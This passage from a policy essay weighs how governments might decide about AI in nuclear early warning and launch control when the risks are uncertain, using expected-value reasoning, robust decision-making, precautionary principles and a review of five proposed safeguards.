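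Its central prediction is also hard to score. The claim that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon" has no date or probability, so a decade without nuclear war would fit it whether or not its reasoning was sound. It would be easier to score a prediction, with a stated probability, that no nuclear-armed state will let software issue a launch order by 2035, because inspectors or insiders could one day contradict it.

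## Deciding what to do when the probability is unknown

Governments are already choosing how to use AI in their nuclear forces, and they cannot wait to find out how accurate the forecasts are. It does not work as a general rule to dismiss the danger because its probability is unknown, as some people do, or to demand action almost regardless of the drawbacks, as others do.

### Ignoring the danger, or treating it as certain

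Being speculative is a poor reason to ignore this risk, because the first clear data could be a nuclear war. Ignoring speculative dangers is often sensible, since officials can't investigate them all and waiting for data usually does little harm. But anyone who dismisses this risk as untested must also dismiss the claim that AI is harmless to deterrence, which is equally untested. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, expects deadly AI mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He also says that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or prolonging a war are still lacking, and he wants governments to do that "homework" first.

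The opposite mistake is to treat any probability as enough because the stakes are so high. Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) reports that, after the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. But if a response is worth $100 billion against a certain attack, it is worth only about $1 billion against a 1% chance of one.

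This rule also supports both banning AI in early warning, because it might cause a false alarm that starts a war, and requiring it, because it might expose a false alarm that the staff would have believed. The rule would even support Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for automatic retaliation, because a surprise attack might otherwise destroy the government before it could respond.

### Multiplying the chance by the deaths

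The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Leonard Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had assigned a probability to every outcome, even if nobody has measured one. On this view, a government that does nothing about AI is also acting on an assumed probability, and it would do better to state it.

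Suppose, using invented figures, that AI adds between one in a million and one in a thousand to the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people. The added expected loss is then between 100 and 100,000 deaths a year.

Suppose a firm rule of human control over launch would remove a tenth of that added risk and cost $20 million a year in inspections, training and paperwork. It would prevent between 10 and 10,000 expected deaths a year, at a cost of $2 million to $2,000 each. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing one death at more than $13 million, so the rule is worth its cost at both ends of the range. It would break even if AI added only about one in 6.5 million to the yearly risk.

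This result assumes the rule has no serious side effects. If the rule made an enemy more confident of destroying the government before anyone could retaliate, and so raised the yearly chance of war by more than one in ten million, it would do more harm than good at the low end. The United States can avoid this by authorising officers to retaliate if the president is dead, but a ruler who distrusts his officers may not want to do the same.

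Nick Bostrom illustrated the main objection to expected value in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that its expected value still exceeds the money in the wallet. Similarly, somebody who wants a policy adopted can always raise its expected value by inventing a larger catastrophe for it to prevent.

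One reply is that larger promises should be less believable. Another is to calculate the break-even probability and ask whether the true probability is likely to be higher, which doesn't require knowing the exact risk. A measure that breaks even only at one in a hundred a year should be scrutinised much more closely than one that breaks even at one in 6.5 million.

### When precaution gives an answer

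The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this version, governments can't justify delay by calling a danger speculative, but they still have to weigh costs to some extent. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove it safe.

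Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because regulation and inaction also carry risks. This is a serious problem for early warning, because a government that rejects AI keeps a system that has already produced false alarms.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to certain cases. It applies when nobody has reliable probabilities, when the cautious option prevents a realistic disaster that the alternatives allow, and when the decision-maker cares little about what the alternatives could gain. These conditions fit a secure state deciding whether to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, since it can already retaliate and would gain very little from automation. They are a poor match for North Korea because its leaders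 may care a great deal about retaliating after their own deaths, so the case for precaution is least persuasive to the governments most tempted to automate a launch.

### Uncertain size and uncertain direction

If people agree that a measure reduces risk but disagree about how much, it can still be worth taking if it is cheap. Uncertainty about whether a measure reduces or increases risk is a more serious problem, and higher stakes do not resolve it. If a war would kill a billion people rather than 100 million, the possible benefit of banning AI from early warning is ten times larger, but so is the possible harm.

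Robust decision-making is a method for choosing a policy when probabilities are unknown. An analyst compares policies across many plausible futures and looks for one that does reasonably well in most of them, even if it is the best in none. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in the RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that full use of AI in early warning would either increase or reduce the yearly chance of war by one in 10,000. A government could also adopt a limited version, in which the software can flag an alarm as doubtful but cannot raise one, and officers still see the original radar and satellite reports. The table shows the change in expected deaths per year compared with a ban.

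| Policy | If AI in warning is harmful | If AI in warning is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Limited use | 1,000 more | 5,000 fewer |
| Full use | 10,000 more | 10,000 fewer |

Limited use still does some harm in the first column, because officers might believe a false alarm more readily if the software failed to flag it as doubtful. The software might also lead them to doubt a real attack, though a country with secure second-strike forces could still retaliate later.

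On these numbers, limited use has the best expected result if the chance that AI is harmful is between about 36% and 83%. Full use is better below that range and a ban is better above it. A government would only need to agree on whether the probability falls within this wide range, not on an exact figure.

The result depends on which futures and policies the analyst chooses. Limited use would look much less attractive if it prevented only 500 deaths in the helpful case. Lempert and his colleagues address this by deliberately searching for assumptions that would make the preferred policy fail, so that critics know which assumptions to challenge. This makes the choice easier to check, but it can't reveal a future that nobody thought to include.

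### Five proposals

All five of the measures below have serious supporters. They differ in how likely they are to backfire.

| Measure | Main cost | How it could increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledges | Little money; some loss of flexibility | False reassurance; weaker deterrence for a state that fears losing its leaders |
| Testing standards | Specialist staff, secure facilities, delay | Too much trust in software that has passed |
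| Agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | Disclosure of secrets | An attacker could pass off an attack as an accident |
| Limits on AI in early warning | Loss of whatever benefits AI offers | Human errors that software would have caught |
| Talks between rivals | Officials' time; some disclosure | Information that helps a rival build better weapons |

**Human-control pledges** have the widest support. Most nuclear-armed states have already made one, and Messmer suggests extending the 2024 Biden-Xi agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or asking each for its own statement if a joint one is too difficult. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India repeated its support at the United Nations in October 2026. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding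 in November that humans should always take part in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

Few governments object to the principle of human control, but several object to particular texts. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three countries repeated their commitment to human control in the same statement. RSIS reports that Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first, while Pakistan wanted the text to cover AI risks outside command systems. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for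 the resolution but said its support was not a licence to use nuclear weapons.

More basically, a pledge might not change anything, because the states that Horowitz expects to be most tempted by automation may refuse to sign. Long calls such agreements the lowest-hanging fruit. They are probably worth having because signing them requires so little, but governments would gain more by defining what they have promised.

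Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition so that Washington and Beijing cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants a rule that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Her rule is narrower than a general promise, and it is much harder to see how it could make war more likely.

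**Testing standards** are a priority for the Federation of American Scientists. Participants at its 2026 roundtable heard that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. The Federation suggests testing for false alarms, enemy manipulation and gradual changes in performance, and testing the staff together with the software. This would require people who understand both AI and nuclear operations, and secure places for them to work. Horowitz's related idea is for rivals to share safety technology that does not improve their weapons, similar to the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He admits that nobody yet knows how this would work technically.

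The main doubt about testing is that a system may do well in simulations and still struggle in real operations, as RSIS points out. A certificate could then make officers trust the system too much. That is a reason to tell operators about its known weaknesses when it is certified, but the tests are still worth running because even a poor test can keep out the worst software.

**An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems** would give governments a way to explain what a malfunctioning machine had done. Horowitz models it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other. He thinks that agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The AI version has a further problem, because a government cannot easily prove that its software's action was an accident.

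Suppose a state would report 90% of its accidents, but would also describe 30% of its deliberate attacks as accidents. A report of an accident would raise the other side's belief that the event was accidental from 50% to 75%, which might be enough to delay retaliation. If the state instead described 90% of its attacks as accidents, the report would leave that belief at 50%.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 is a first step. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command. Horowitz expects the United States to be cautious because disclosure might help China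 make its AI more reliable. But a brief message that a system has malfunctioned need not reveal how it works, so this concern applies more to routine technical exchanges than to an emergency channel.

**Limits on AI in early warning** divide experts more than pledges do. The UN General Assembly expressed concern that AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce misleading outputs. Long thinks AI would probably add only a modest risk of false alarms, and Messmer thinks it might give leaders more time. A total ban is hard to justify while experts disagree about whether AI would help or harm. Keeping the original sensor reports visible is much easier to justify, since both sides should want a way to catch the software's errors. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests barriers against function creep, so that a tool for sorting images could not gradually gain a role in launch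 decisions without a new review.

Talks between rivals require few resources and can adapt as the technology changes. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes how the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, helped the United States communicate during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. President Obama used a later version in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. These cases show that a channel can stay useful for decades and serve purposes its founders did not foresee, but they do not show that it prevented a war.

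Such arrangements are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Chris McGuire, the former American official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. His view is a reason to keep expectations modest, but even modest talks could settle what each side means by human control.

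### Which study is worth paying for

Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed how to calculate that value by comparing the expected result of deciding now with the expected result of deciding after getting the information.

A study that narrowed the estimate of AI's added risk from the original range to between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 would have almost no value for deciding whether to require human control over launch, because that rule already passed at both ends of the original range. This would be true even though the study would be scientifically impressive.

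Early warning is different. In the earlier table, limited use prevents 2,000 expected deaths a year if AI is equally likely to be harmful or helpful. A perfect study would let the government ban AI if it is harmful and use it fully if it is helpful, preventing 5,000 deaths a year on average, so the study is worth up to 3,000 expected lives a year. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about 1,100. These figures come from invented risks, but they show why research on whether AI helps or harms should be funded before more precise estimates of the size of the effect.

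The most useful affordable study is probably a shadow trial. A military would run the software on live warning data for two years without showing its output to the duty officers, then compare its judgments with theirs. In 1979 and 1980, American officers held nearly 100 conferences a year about possible threats. At that rate, the trial would include about 200 events that prompted a conference. If the software never mistook one for an attack, researchers could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate for such events was below about 1.5%. They would still need simulations to find out whether it would miss a real attack.

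A shadow trial also can't show how officers would respond to the software. To test that, the same military could repeat the undergraduate thesis's simulated false alarm with several hundred officers, adding a human adviser for comparison and some correct warnings. The results could help the government make a better decision even if it kept them secret, but outsiders couldn't check them.

Disclosing the details of one reported incident could cost even less. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report produced by AI nearly led to war between the United States and China in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran. "Nearly" is vague, as the arguments over the Petrov incident show. An official account of who believed the report, how far up the chain of command it went and who caught the error would be far more informative than another simulated crisis. If the report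 reached senior commanders unchallenged, governments would have good reason to tighten the rules for ordinary intelligence software, whereas the case would be partly reassuring if an analyst rejected it within minutes.

### What a false warning costs

Publicising a danger that turns out to be small also does harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in a 2009 study that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. The likely reason is that people had stopped taking shelter. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours, but a warning about AI and nuclear war may never do so. People could therefore lose trust in such warnings more slowly, and those who issue them could get no feedback to make them more careful.

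Experts can limit the harm to their credibility from a warning that doesn't come true by saying how likely they think the danger is and what they want done about it. If nothing happens, someone who said "there may be a 1% chance, and this rule has few drawbacks" has not been discredited, but someone who said that disaster was coming may find it harder to get people to listen to the next warning, including one about a different nuclear danger.

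AI also competes for attention with other nuclear risks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. If the yearly chance of nuclear war from all other causes were one in 1,000 and AI added one in 100,000, reducing the risk from other causes by 1% would do as much good as eliminating AI's contribution. If AI instead added one in 1,000, it would double the total risk and deserve as much attention as everything else combined. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so it would be unwise to move most arms control staff to AI, or to assign none.

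Some measures avoid this choice because they reduce the danger from false alarms whatever causes them, whether a language model or a 46-cent chip. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that draws attention to weapons kept ready for immediate launch, and it supports taking them off high alert. Critics reply that in a crisis both sides might race to make their weapons ready again, so it is disputed whether this step would make war less likely. But if governments could prevent that race, leaders would have more time to discover an error.
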